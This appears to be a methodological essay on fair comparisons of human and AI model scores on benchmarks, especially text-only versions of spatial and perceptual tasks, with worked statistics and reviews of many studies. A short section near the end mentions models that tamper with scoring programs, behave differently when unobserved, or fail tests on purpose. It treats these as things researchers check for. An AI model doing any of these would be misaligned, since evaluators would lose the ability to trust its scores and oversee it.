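Unlike models, online participants can lose interest, especially when the questions are long descriptions of furniture. Cowley and colleagues recruited on Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and used completion times from a pilot to set a rate of roughly $15 an hour. People paid by the task can still earn more per hour by hurrying. A small bonus for correct answers, like the $5 for each finished game in the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, gives them a reason to be careful.

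In the same experiment, a tenth of the trials were attention checks or very easy questions with a clear answer. Such checks are useful, but using easy versions of the task itself may exclude people who are trying hard and find the task difficult. The remaining participants will then score higher on average than the population they are supposed to represent. A check like "Select the third option" avoids this problem. Researchers should also set the exclusion rule before they see any scores, and report the average with and without the exclusions.

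Online participants can paste a text-only question into a chatbot in a few seconds, so the "human" score may partly be a model's score. A supervised session is the most reliable safeguard, but it costs more and usually limits the sample to people who live nearby.

Time limits affect people and models differently. People slow down and get tired, so Cowley and colleagues limited the number of trials each person did. The closest equivalent for a model is a limit on how much reasoning it can write, which made a large difference to GPT-5 in the imagery experiment. Millière and Rathkopf argue that if a model fails when allowed only a little reasoning, that is poor evidence that it lacks the ability. The same is true of a person who runs out of time. The doctors who spent under 12 minutes on each of Microsoft's difficult cases might have done better with an hour.

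Minutes of human effort can't be converted into units of computation, so the best a researcher can do is measure people and the model at several settings each, for instance by recording people's best answer after two minutes, after five minutes and when they choose to stop. If the model is ahead of people at every setting, the choice of time limit can't explain its lead. If the order changes between settings, the report should give all the scores.

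### Permitted aids

Before deciding what aids to allow, a researcher has to decide whether memory is part of the ability being tested. Cowley and colleagues wanted to test how well people learn from one example, not how well they remember. Participants studied five examples of each of five kinds of unfamiliar computer-generated objects, then a single example of a sixth kind, and then sorted further objects into these six classes. Because a computer program could store every image perfectly, the researchers showed participants a blurred reminder of each class while they answered.

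The reminders made the comparison fairer, but participants may have matched each object to the blurred pictures without using what they had learned. Participants were told not to do this, but Cowley and colleagues concede that they cannot be certain that everyone complied. Other aids, such as the list of moves in the box search or a pencil in the imagery experiment, can also change what a test measures.

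Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who can't solve a maths problem mentally but solves it at once with pen and paper. Nobody would conclude that the student doesn't know the maths. The main human condition should therefore let people keep the text in view and write on paper, since the model has external memory too, unless the benchmark specifically tests memory or imagery. If the model can run code, people could have a calculator or a spreadsheet. A second group without these aids would show how much difference they make.

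Researchers should also photograph participants' scratch paper to see whether they drew a map, made a table or wrote nothing. If most people start by drawing the scene, the text-only version partly tests the ability to turn text into pictures.

### Sampling the items

People rarely have the patience for a whole benchmark, so they usually answer a sample of the questions. The safest sample is either random or takes the same share of questions from every topic and level of difficulty. The report should give the model's score on that sample as well as on the full set. Cowley and colleagues gave people and the computer program the same 200 trials, chosen to represent the whole collection.

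They also suggest leaving out trials that are too difficult or frustrating, because people may give up. This can improve the data, but it raises the human average if the model is still tested on those trials. A similar bias arises when designers choose a benchmark's questions based on whether people solved them, as they did with the games in ARC-AGI-3. In both cases, the human score should come from a new group of people.

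The questions are also a sample of all the questions the designers could have written. Bean, Kearns and colleagues found that 27.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed were built at least partly from whatever material was convenient. They give the example of AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score is therefore weak evidence of ability on problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle. A text-only benchmark could have the same problem if its designers used only scenes that were easy to describe.

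### Scoring both sides by the same rule

Even a small change in the answer format can make a comparison misleading. The Virology Capabilities Test asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. In the easier version, the solver picks one correct answer. In the harder version, which the test's designers recommend, the solver has to identify every correct answer. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the easier version, but 44% and 35% on the harder one. (The two versions had slightly different questions, which may account for some of the drop.)

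The published scores for human experts come from the harder version. Reed and colleagues added these scores to Google's results beside a Gemini score from the easier version, and noted the difference. Some of Gemini's apparent advantage over the experts on that test may come from the answer format.

More than four fifths of the benchmarks in the construct-validity review scored at least some questions by exact match with the expected answer. Exact matching is simple to apply but penalises people for typing errors and models for unwanted brackets. Bean, Kearns and colleagues recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the required format, and letting it try again if it can't. People should have the same chance to correct a formatting mistake.

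If the answers need human judgement, the graders should not know which ones came from a model. Longer answers can reveal the source, so it helps to set the same length limit for people and models. The scoring rule also has to cover "I don't know" answers. Many people leave a question blank when they are unsure, while models usually answer, and a guess between two options is right half the time. Telling everyone to guess when unsure removes the models' advantage.

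### Average, best, expert or majority

A single group of people can produce several "human scores". *MindCube* (2025), a benchmark about building a mental model of a space from a few images, had five annotators each answer every question in a small version of the test, and it reports their highest, lowest and average scores. Many other reports give only one human score, and readers have to find out which kind it is.

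Suppose that five people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Their majority is right whenever at least three of them are, and the probability of this is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

A model that scores 78% is therefore above the average individual, at 70%, and below the majority, at 83.7%. On 99.8% of the questions, at least one of the five people will be right, so someone could also correctly report that people can solve almost all of them.

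The majority gains this much only if people make different mistakes. If all five know the answers to the same 70% of the questions and share a misconception about the rest, their majority also scores 70%. Real groups fall between these cases. In the study of friends and strangers by Girard and colleagues, about 30 people judged each video clip, and individuals were correct 60.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been correct nearly 90% of the time, but it was correct 71.9% of the time. Voting can also lower the score. If each of the five people is independently right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the questions are misleading, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

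The best individual's score has a different problem, because it rises with the number of people tested. If 20 people each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, the best score among them on a 20-question test will average about 88%, and the excess over 70% is due to luck alone. To find out how good the top scorer is, researchers would have to retest that person on new questions.

The average human score is usually the right one for a claim about a typical person, provided the report also shows how much people vary. An expert score is more useful when the model might replace or advise an expert. A majority-vote score makes sense if a committee normally does the work, but the model should then be allowed to pool several answers too. For a claim that a model surpasses all people, even the best score among a few hundred volunteers is a weak standard.

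### The crossed design

None of these precautions shows how much of the gap between people and models comes from the format. That takes a crossed design, with four scores. Call the models' scores Mt for text and Mp for the perceptual version, and the human scores Ht and Hp. The effect of the format on the gap is

(Mt − Ht) − (Mp − Hp)

A positive result means switching to text improves the model's position relative to people. Zero means the gap is the same in both formats, though it may still be large.

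The hard version of the box search by Haznitrama and colleagues filled all four cells. These are the scores when people could see a record of their earlier moves, as the model could:

| Who took the test | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.631 |
| People | 0.970 | 0.957 |

The effect of the format is therefore

(1.000 − 0.970) − (0.631 − 0.957) = 0.030 + 0.326 = 0.356

so text moves the gap by about 36 points in GPT-5's favour. To see where this comes from, it helps to compare each side with itself. GPT-5 gained 0.369 from the switch to text, and people gained 0.013. Practically the whole effect comes from the model's difficulty with pictures. The formula would have given the same result if the model had been equally good in both formats and people had been 36 points worse with text, so a report should always give the four scores as well.

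The estimate also needs more data than a simple comparison. If each of the four scores has a standard error of 3 points and they are independent, the standard error of the format effect is

√(3² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = 6 points

and the effect has to reach about 12 points before it stands out clearly from chance. Having the same people take both formats usually reduces this error, because differences in their general ability cancel out. They shouldn't see the same question twice, however. One half of the group can take the first 50 items as text and the rest as pictures, while the other half does the reverse.

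Scores close to 100% are harder to interpret. Suppose people drop from 98% to 90% on the text-only version, while a model drops from 60% to 52%. Both have lost 8 points, so the formula gives zero. But people now make five times as many mistakes, while the model makes only a fifth more. Using items of medium difficulty for both people and the model makes this ambiguity less likely.

### When a cell is empty

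Researchers often give the model text and show people pictures, so that the published gap is Mt − Hp. This can be split into two parts:

Mt − Hp = (Mt − Ht) + (Ht − Hp)

The difference between a model's score on text and people's scores on pictures has two parts. The first is the gap between the model and people on text, and the second is the change in people's scores when they get text instead of pictures. To measure either part, researchers need to test people on the text version.

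For example, suppose a model scores 80% on text and 30% on pictures, and people score 75% on pictures. Comparing the model's text score with people's picture score gives the model an apparent lead of 5 points. If people also scored 75% on text, the model would lead by 5 points on the text version. If they scored 40%, the model would lead by 40 points on text, but people would have lost 35 points to the format. If they scored 85%, perhaps because the text names objects that are hard to make out in the pictures, the model would be behind. The format effect, which is the model's gain from pictures to text minus people's gain, would be 50, 85 or 40 points in these three cases. ConceptARC also lacks a human score on text, since nobody has tested people on the digit version of its tasks.

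Without scores for people on the text version, the other three cells still support some conclusions. The model's scores alone show that it does 50 points better with text than with pictures. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) reports similar evidence for a set of spatial puzzles. One of Alibaba's Qwen models solved about 10% of them from text, but only 2.8% when it also received the pictures that human participants had seen. This shows that the pictures made the task harder for the model, but not how people would do with the text.

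Each score should also go in the right cell. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (2026) compares seven models with people on SPaRC, another collection of spatial puzzles. It takes a human score of 98% from an earlier paper, sets it beside 38.0% for the best model, and describes this as a gap on "a purely textual presentation". That description is correct only if the people also received the puzzles as text. If they solved drawings, the 98% is Hp, and the 60-point gap reflects both the difference between people and the model and the difference between drawings and text.

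### Identical or equally suitable inputs

A crossed design gives people and models identical inputs in each format, but identical inputs may not make the comparison fair. Firestone (2020) takes up this question in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, starting with how psychologists compare different kinds of minds. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and a test that required good hand control would have missed this.

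Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, one of which is to give the machine human limitations. Researchers can make a program mistake a cat for a dog by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Part of this difference between people and programs comes from the eye. When one team first filtered the images through a model of the human retina, fooling the programs took changes large enough to make the cat look like a dog to people too.

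Another way is to give people the machine's limitations. Some image programs classify meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People wouldn't describe the patterns that way, but the programs are limited to a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels too, their choices matched the programs' labels more often than chance would predict.

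Sometimes, however, Firestone thinks each side should get a different test. A psychologist who compares how rats and adults respond to rewards uses different rewards for each. In his example from machine vision, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy fell sharply once the patch shrank below a certain size, while the programs' accuracy declined gradually. This seemed to be a basic difference until another team noticed that the patches had been chosen to suit people. When the patches were chosen to suit the programs, the programs' accuracy also fell sharply.

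*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) also warns that a human point of view can bias how researchers interpret their results. Text-only benchmarks can have the opposite bias, because their designers often chose the format to suit the model.

Cowley and colleagues build on Firestone's paper but put more weight on matching. They recommend giving people and programs the same stimuli and trials, so that neither side gets easier questions. In practice the two positions are close, since Cowley and colleagues' own experiment gave people blurred reminders, which they needed as a memory aid.

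The better choice depends on the claim. If a company wants to know whether a model or an employee will make fewer mistakes with written records, both should get the records. If a researcher wants to know which is better at spatial reasoning, then under Firestone's argument people can get pictures and the model can get digits, as in most ARC comparisons. But the researcher then has to show that each side got a suitable format, and a crossed design can provide this evidence. The researcher can compare the model's score in its better format with people's score in theirs. In the box search, the better format would be text for both, although people did almost as well with pictures.

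A difference can remain even when the test is fair. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so psychologists tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar. Firestone regards this result as much better evidence that chimpanzees lack human language than their failure to speak.

### A protocol for text-only benchmarks

Before comparing scores, the designers should check that a person can work out the answer to each question from the description. Sometimes an ordinary human baseline shows this. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that people scored 100% on its text-only questions about a rotating viewpoint, so the descriptions can't have left out anything essential. If people score 60%, the questions they missed might be hard, ambiguous or impossible.

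A few careful readers with paper and unlimited time can check whether each item can be answered from its text. They should write down how they reached each answer, because a correct answer can be a guess. If three people guess on a question with four options, at least two of them will be right about 16% of the time. An item may be answerable even if all three readers fail, so the designers should get a chance to show that the answer follows from the text. If they can't, the item should be removed for both people and models.

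A study could then go through these steps:

1. Write down the claim, the ability it concerns and the group of people it refers to. Decide whether memory or mental imagery is part of that ability.
2. Check every item with the careful readers, and don't use their scores as the human baseline.
3. Run a small pilot to test the instructions, the pay and the length of the session. Use the spread of its scores to estimate how many people the main study needs.
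4. Fix the exclusion rules, the scoring rule and the main comparison before collecting the data.
5. Recruit people who have not worked on the benchmark or seen its items. Teach them the notation with separate practice items until their scores level off.
6. Let people keep the text in view, take notes and work without a tight time limit. Give a second group stricter conditions if the effect of memory or time matters to the claim.
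7. Give people and models the same items in both formats, and make sure that no person sees an item twice.
8. Use the same answer format for everyone, and hide the source of each answer from any human graders.
9. Report all four average scores with their uncertainty, the spread between individuals, and the model's version, tools and reasoning settings. Publish the individual answers, without names, so that others can calculate a majority score or apply a different scoring rule.

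## What a human score below the model's can mean

Suppose a team follows this protocol and people still score below the model on written descriptions of rooms. The model may be better at spatial reasoning, but the team should check three other explanations first.

The benchmark may be a stress test, which its designers made harder or less natural than ordinary use to find where performance breaks down. A club player who plays chess without seeing the board will lose pieces she would normally protect, but this doesn't show that she is a weak player. If the designers claim only to test reasoning from long descriptions, a lower human score is unsurprising and not a problem.

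The benchmark may also be mislabeled as a test of spatial understanding when differences in score come mainly from how well test-takers handle long symbolic text. In that case, the designers should change either the label or the test.

People and the model may also solve the items by different methods. Even equal scores would hide this difference, as they did in ConceptARC, where o3 often produced the correct grid using an unintended rule.

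Each explanation suggests something to check:

| Explanation | What to check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Human scores with the picture, or with notes and the text in view | They recover, and the designers' claim is only about text |
| Wrong label | Whether scores predict performance on the real task | They predict it poorly |
| Different methods | Whether items that are hard for people are hard for the model | The hard items differ |

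More than one explanation can be true at once. In both a stress test and a test with the wrong label, the format lowers human scores, so they should recover when the format changes. The two cases differ in what the test is claimed to measure. For example, the same 200 room descriptions can be a good test of reasoning from text but a bad test of spatial understanding.

A simple measure of recovery is the share of the gap that an aid closes:

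(human score with the aid − human score without it) / (model's score − human score without the aid)

In the hard box search, a record of earlier moves closed about four fifths of the gap between people and GPT-5. This fraction is unreliable when the original gap is small. If people trail by 3 points and each score is uncertain by 3 points, the fraction could be almost any number.

If people's scores don't recover when they have the picture, a pencil and plenty of time, the format is probably not the main cause, and a real advantage for the model becomes more likely. Once the conditions match, human errors should count too, and should not all be blamed on tiredness or memory while every model error is treated as a lack of understanding. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's word for this double standard, "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhuman performance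 against an inflated idea of human competence.

### Whether the same items are hard

Two solvers who each get 70 of 100 items right may have missed the same 30 items or have no misses in common. To find out, researchers can rank the items by how many people got them right, rank them again by how often the model did, and correlate the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

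In *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, Panda (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a 53-question test of how well people read charts. The main aim was to see whether a model would answer like a poor or a good chart reader if told to act as one. The model took the test in three such roles and also without a role, answering each question ten times. It did this both with images of the charts and with text descriptions that listed the data values and described the visual features. The human results came from 191 Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the charts.

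| | Charts | Text descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| People, average score | 0.65 | no data |
| Claude with no role, average score | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Correlation between Claude's difficulty ranking and people's | 0.23 to 0.44 | −0.23 to −0.09 |

Claude tended to have trouble with the same questions as people when it was given the charts, but this relationship disappeared when it was given the text. This is probably because people have to read a value off an axis, while the description includes it. People averaged only 0.56 on questions that asked for a single value.

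Panda counts the ability to turn visual features into data values as one part of chart literacy. The text description already gives those values, so Claude's score of 0.97 on the text is poor evidence that it can read charts. Claude scored 28 points lower with the charts.

The negative correlations do not mean that the hardest questions became the easiest. With 53 items, two unrelated rankings will usually have a correlation between about −0.27 and 0.27, and all the text results and two of the four chart results fall in this range. Claude also got nearly everything right from the text, with mistakes adding up to fewer than two questions' worth. This left most questions tied as the easiest, and a ranking with that many ties can hardly correlate with any other. A fairer check would use descriptions hard enough that the model gets a third of the questions wrong.

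In the same study, Panda also measured similarity by comparing how often people and Claude chose each answer. By this measure, Claude was slightly more like people with text than with charts. This is probably because the right answer is usually the most popular one, so a model that is nearly always right will usually choose the same answer as most people.

The model's 32-point lead (0.97 against 0.65) compares its score on the text descriptions with people's score on the charts. When both had the charts, the model led by only 4 points. People might also have done better with the descriptions, since the text gives them the values they had trouble reading. Here too, a crossed design would have helped, because it would have tested people on the descriptions as well.

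Noise limits what a difficulty correlation can show. If the reliability of a ranking is the correlation you would expect between two independent measurements of it, the highest correlation to expect between people and a model is roughly

√(reliability of the human ranking × reliability of the model's ranking)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, even a model that found each item exactly as difficult as people do would have an average correlation with them of only about 0.63. Researchers should estimate this limit before they conclude from a low correlation that the model and people use different methods.

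A high correlation doesn't prove that people and the model use the same method either, because long items may be hard whatever the method. A different method can also be a good one. Multiplying 4,729 × 8,316 is no harder for a pocket calculator than 7 × 8, and it gets both right. A difference in method matters most when somebody wants to predict how a model will do on new items, because experience with people is then a poor guide to where the model will fail.

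### When the answer is in the picture

People can score far above models when a benchmark requires them to examine the image itself. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) describe ActiveVision, a benchmark of 17 tasks such as following one rope through a tangle, counting closed loops, or finding every patch of fabric with the same outline. They designed the tasks so that no short description contains the answer. For example, twenty randomly scattered dots have 190 pairwise spatial relations, too many for any sensible caption to list. An image generator then turned each computer drawing into a realistic scene. A tangle of curves, for instance, might become ropes on driftwood.

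| Who took the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Three people | 96.1% |
| Claude Fable 5, writing and running its own code | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5, writing and running its own code | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% |

People took about half a minute per item, while the models with code took 12 to 15 minutes. Extra reasoning had helped GPT-5 a lot on the umbrella task, but here it raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%. GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% without the image.

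The comparison used only 85 items and three people, but the gap is much too large to be chance. The human score is also a useful check on the answer key. If the image generator had often merged two ropes or lost a loop, people would have got those items wrong.

Zhang and colleagues did not test text versions of these tasks, so the scores can't show whether the models would do well on the same problems given an exact description of the scene. They do show that it would be risky to let a model trace the wiring in a photograph based on a good score on described scenes.

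Newer models have improved at perception but still miss things people can see. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions about images, covering skills such as reading text, following lines and judging directions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% correctly in at least one of three attempts. It scored 27.5% on counting.

One question asks for the text in a speech bubble, which reads "cirto". Four leading models, GPT-6 Astra among them, answered "Grito" in every attempt. That is Spanish for "shout" and suits the shape of the bubble, but it isn't what the bubble says. The models seem to have relied on what they expected to find there. (A tired proofreader might make the same mistake.)

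Su and colleagues kept a question only if three reviewers independently answered it correctly, each within one minute, so the reviewers' score on the final set is 100% by design. A new group of people would score lower, because some questions will have passed by luck. It would therefore be wrong to compare the 65.6% with a human score of 100%, and Su and colleagues deliberately report no overall human score.

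Suppose half of the candidate questions are ones that 95% of people get right, and 60% get the other half right. The chance that all three reviewers succeed is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 for an easy question and 0.6³ = 0.216 for a hard one, so about 80% of the questions that survive will be easy ones. New people would then average

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.88

which is higher than the 77.5% they would have scored on all the candidates, but well short of 100%. In practice, reviewers also rejected unclear questions, which would raise the score. On the other hand, one of the published examples requires counting 106 rings of the same colour, and it is hard to believe that most people would manage that in a minute.

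After the human checks, Su and colleagues also removed questions that models answered easily, but they did not report which models they used or how many questions they removed. Choosing items that people can solve and models can't guarantees a gap in people's favour. A designer could create the opposite gap by keeping only text items that models solve and people miss.

The three attempts, by contrast, helped the models. With one attempt, GPT-6 Astra's average score must be between 21.9% and 65.6%. The lower figure assumes it got each solved question right only once in three tries, and the higher assumes it always gave the same answers.

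The benchmark is therefore good evidence that ordinary people can still answer many questions that the best models often can't, but weak evidence of how large the difference is in everyday seeing. ActiveVision has less of this problem, because a computer generated its items at random and nobody is reported to have selected them by who could solve them. However, its designers chose the 17 kinds of task to expose a particular weakness.

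### Should models take human tests at all?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a comparison between people and models often has no clear meaning. They point out that a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm may display a number even though the arm has no pulse. Similarly, an intelligence or personality test will produce a score for a language model whether or not the model has the trait.

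Their argument depends on how psychologists build a test. The designers choose questions, give them to a sample of the people the test is for, and check that the answers vary in the way their theory predicts. A simple version of the theory is

answer to question i = αᵢ + λᵢ × trait + error

where αᵢ is a constant and λᵢ, the loading, measures how strongly the trait affects the answer. The test can compare two groups only if it has measurement invariance. This means that people with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

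Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a personality question about being inventive. In a sample of 470 people, the question's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. Most of the variation in GPT-4's answers therefore came from something that did not resemble human open-mindedness.

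Average scores would not reveal this. Many personality tests ask about a trait in both directions, such as "is outgoing" and "tends to be quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second kind. A model that answers "agree a little" to everything gets 4 out of 5 on the first kind and 2 on the second, which average to 3. Human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look normal. This is a realistic worry because *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work in which models often agreed with both a statement and its opposite.

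The GPT-4 example is limited because it treats repeated runs of one old model as if they were a population, which Sühr and colleagues acknowledge is disputable. Also, 18 of the test's 60 questions had to be left out because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way in every run.

Their argument also has a consequence for text-only benchmarks that they don't discuss. If psychologists calibrated a spatial test with pictures, that calibration no longer holds, even for people, once paragraphs replace the pictures. Two people with the same spatial ability may get different scores because one remembers text better. Although the test was designed for people, it needs to be checked again for them as well as for models.

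One good reply to the demand to stop is that the argument is much stronger for personality than for problems with a checkable answer. It makes sense to doubt whether GPT-4 is open-minded, but a model that completes a matrix correctly has solved that problem, whether or not this reveals a trait. A company choosing between a model and an employee for a task may need only their success rates on it.

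Sühr and colleagues consider Moritz Hardt's view that benchmarks have driven progress in machine learning. When researchers recreated the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed nearly the same. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but they argue that these rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and people are not. A model's lead over people on one task may therefore disappear on another, as it did when people and models had to find their way around a picture.

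A middle position is to keep the methods of psychological testing without simply reusing the tests. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends adapting human tests where their assumptions hold and building new ones where they don't. *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2023) is more optimistic about what the methods can do. In one of its examples, a system that solves an item of difficulty 0.6 and fails one of difficulty 0.8 probably has an ability between the two. This inference holds only if the difficulties are right for the system. Difficulties measured on people would have been useless for predicting Claude's mistakes on the chart descriptions, so they would have to be measured on models instead.

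Tests made for AI would have problems too. Psychologists can sample English-speaking adults, but nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. Thousands are available, many of them variants of the same few, and they change quickly. Sühr and colleagues list these as open problems, so there is not yet a replacement for the human tests that researchers are being advised to stop using.

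Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recommends that a test for both people and AI avoid relying on knowledge that only people acquire. It should also avoid constraints that favour machines but are unrelated to intelligence, such as a need for fast reactions. Having to remember a thousand digits seems to be another such constraint.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against overcorrecting, because a model can answer incorrectly for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. If a human test is doubtful evidence that a model has an ability, failing it is also doubtful evidence that the model lacks that ability.

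Researchers can also check a test by seeing whether its scores predict behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examines tests of sexism, racism and morality, and concludes that a test's validity for people should not be assumed to extend to models. It recommends testing behaviour in situations close to the real task. Similarly, in the British study of medical chatbots, high scores on written cases did not carry over to conversations with the public.

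To check a room-description benchmark, researchers could have a hundred people take the test and then find their way around an unfamiliar building. If the scores predicted reading speed much better than wayfinding, the label "spatial reasoning" would be wrong for people. They would need a separate check for models, perhaps in a simulated building, because a score can predict an ability well in one group and poorly in the other.

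### Saying what a score should mean

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, want evaluators to explain how they get from a score to a claim about ability. Reporting average accuracy looks like a way to avoid theory, but they point out that it has one built in:

observed score = true score + random error

If errors really are random, they cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that models' errors are often systematic, and write a fuller version for each question:

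observed score = true score + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

People's errors on text-only versions of perceptual tasks often can't reasonably be treated as random, even if that assumption is somewhat reasonable for people's errors elsewhere. Suppose people could solve 90% of a set of room puzzles in an actual room, and the written format lowers their score by 20 points. A test with 50 questions will give a score of about 70%. A test with 5,000 questions will estimate that 70% much more precisely, but it won't remove the 20-point error, because the format affects every question.

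Some of the theories Jo and Wilson discuss divide a task into skills. In one of them, a solver who has all the necessary skills succeeds except for an occasional slip, while one who lacks any of them can only guess. Imagine a puzzle with four options that requires both spatial reasoning and remembering the layout, with a 5% chance of a slip. A person who reasons perfectly well but loses track of the layout half the time will score

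0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.60

A model with the same spatial skill as the people tested, and with the layout in its prompt, will score 0.95. An evaluator who considers only spatial reasoning will attribute the whole 35-point gap to it, even though the model and the people don't differ in spatial reasoning.

Jo and Wilson show with real data that such choices matter. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks, including recommending films and recognising sarcasm. Under one theory, bad film recommendations counted as a sign of weak social reasoning. When they added general knowledge as a separate skill, weak general knowledge accounted for part of the poor performance, and the estimates of the same models' social reasoning rose markedly.

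They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers state what a higher score means, which skills the questions need, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. For a text-only benchmark, researchers should also state whether remembering the text is part of the ability being tested. That would settle whether a low human score is a finding about that ability or a side effect of having to remember the text.

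Jo and Wilson answer two objections. The first comes from researchers who use benchmarks as quick engineering tools and find a simple average good enough. Jo and Wilson don't object to this use, but they note that people often repeat the scores later as evidence about progress or safety, when the unstated assumptions start to matter. The second comes from researchers who care only whether a benchmark predicts results in the real world. This objection is harder to dismiss, because a theory of skills is of little use if it predicts nothing, and several theories may fit the same scores. Jo and Wilson reply that prediction and a theory of skills complement each other. If nobody knows why a score predicts well, it is hard to tell when it will stop doing so, for instance when a task moves from text to pictures.

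### A test that misses its target and a model with unwanted aims

People sometimes call a test "misaligned" when it doesn't measure what its designers intended, but in AI safety, misalignment means that a model pursues aims people do not want it to have. A wrong label is a fault in the test, and the designers can fix it without changing any model.

A score gap in either direction is not evidence of misalignment in the safety sense. A model may have harmless or harmful aims whether it beats people at imagining umbrellas or fails to count rings. The unintended rules o3 used in ConceptARC don't show an unwanted aim either, because they fitted the examples it was given.

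To learn about a model's aims, researchers have to look at what it does when it could gain something by going against its instructions or its users' interests. For instance, they could check whether it tampers with the scoring program or behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. A model might also fail a test deliberately. This would matter a great deal for safety, but its average score would look the same as if it couldn't do the task.

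Scores can still be relevant to safety in other ways. A model that is better than people at a dangerous skill could do more damage if it had unwanted aims, and a model that fails where people succeed may cause accidents even if its aims are good. Su and colleagues warn against using HumanSightBench alone to judge safety or readiness for real-world use, and the same caution applies to text-only tests.

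### When people are the answer key

In most of the tests discussed so far, the correct answer doesn't depend on what people think, such as whether the token is in the box. But a social norm exists only if enough people share it. If a benchmark asks whether it is acceptable to eat a hot meal on a crowded commuter train, the designers usually have to ask people and treat the most common answer as correct.

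A moderately low human score then follows from the scoring rule. Suppose 60% of a large panel say that the meal is slightly rude, 25% say it is fine and 15% say it is very rude. The answer key is "slightly rude", so new people from the same population will score 60% on this question on average. A model that can predict the most common answer will score 100%. It has beaten the average person at predicting that answer, but the 40% who disagreed may know what most people think and have a different opinion.

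As in the emotional intelligence tests, part of such a gap may exist because people answer for themselves while the model predicts the expected answer. A fairer comparison would ask both the people and the model what most people would say. Researchers could also have the model estimate all three percentages and compare its estimates with the panel's, which would give it credit for predicting that people disagree.

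A human score well below the panel's own level of agreement is more worrying. If 60% of the panel chose the keyed answer but only 35% of a new group do, and the new group is large enough to rule out chance, either the key or the description is probably at fault. The panel may have come from another country or generation, or it may have watched a video in which the other passengers moved away, while the new group read a sentence that mentioned only the meal.

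Showing the video to half of another new group and the text to the rest would help to show whether the fault is in the description or the answer key. If the viewers agree with the key and the readers don't, the description has left out something important. If neither half agrees with the key, the designers should look again at it and at the people who supplied it. Until they do, a model's high score shows only that it agrees with the original panel.
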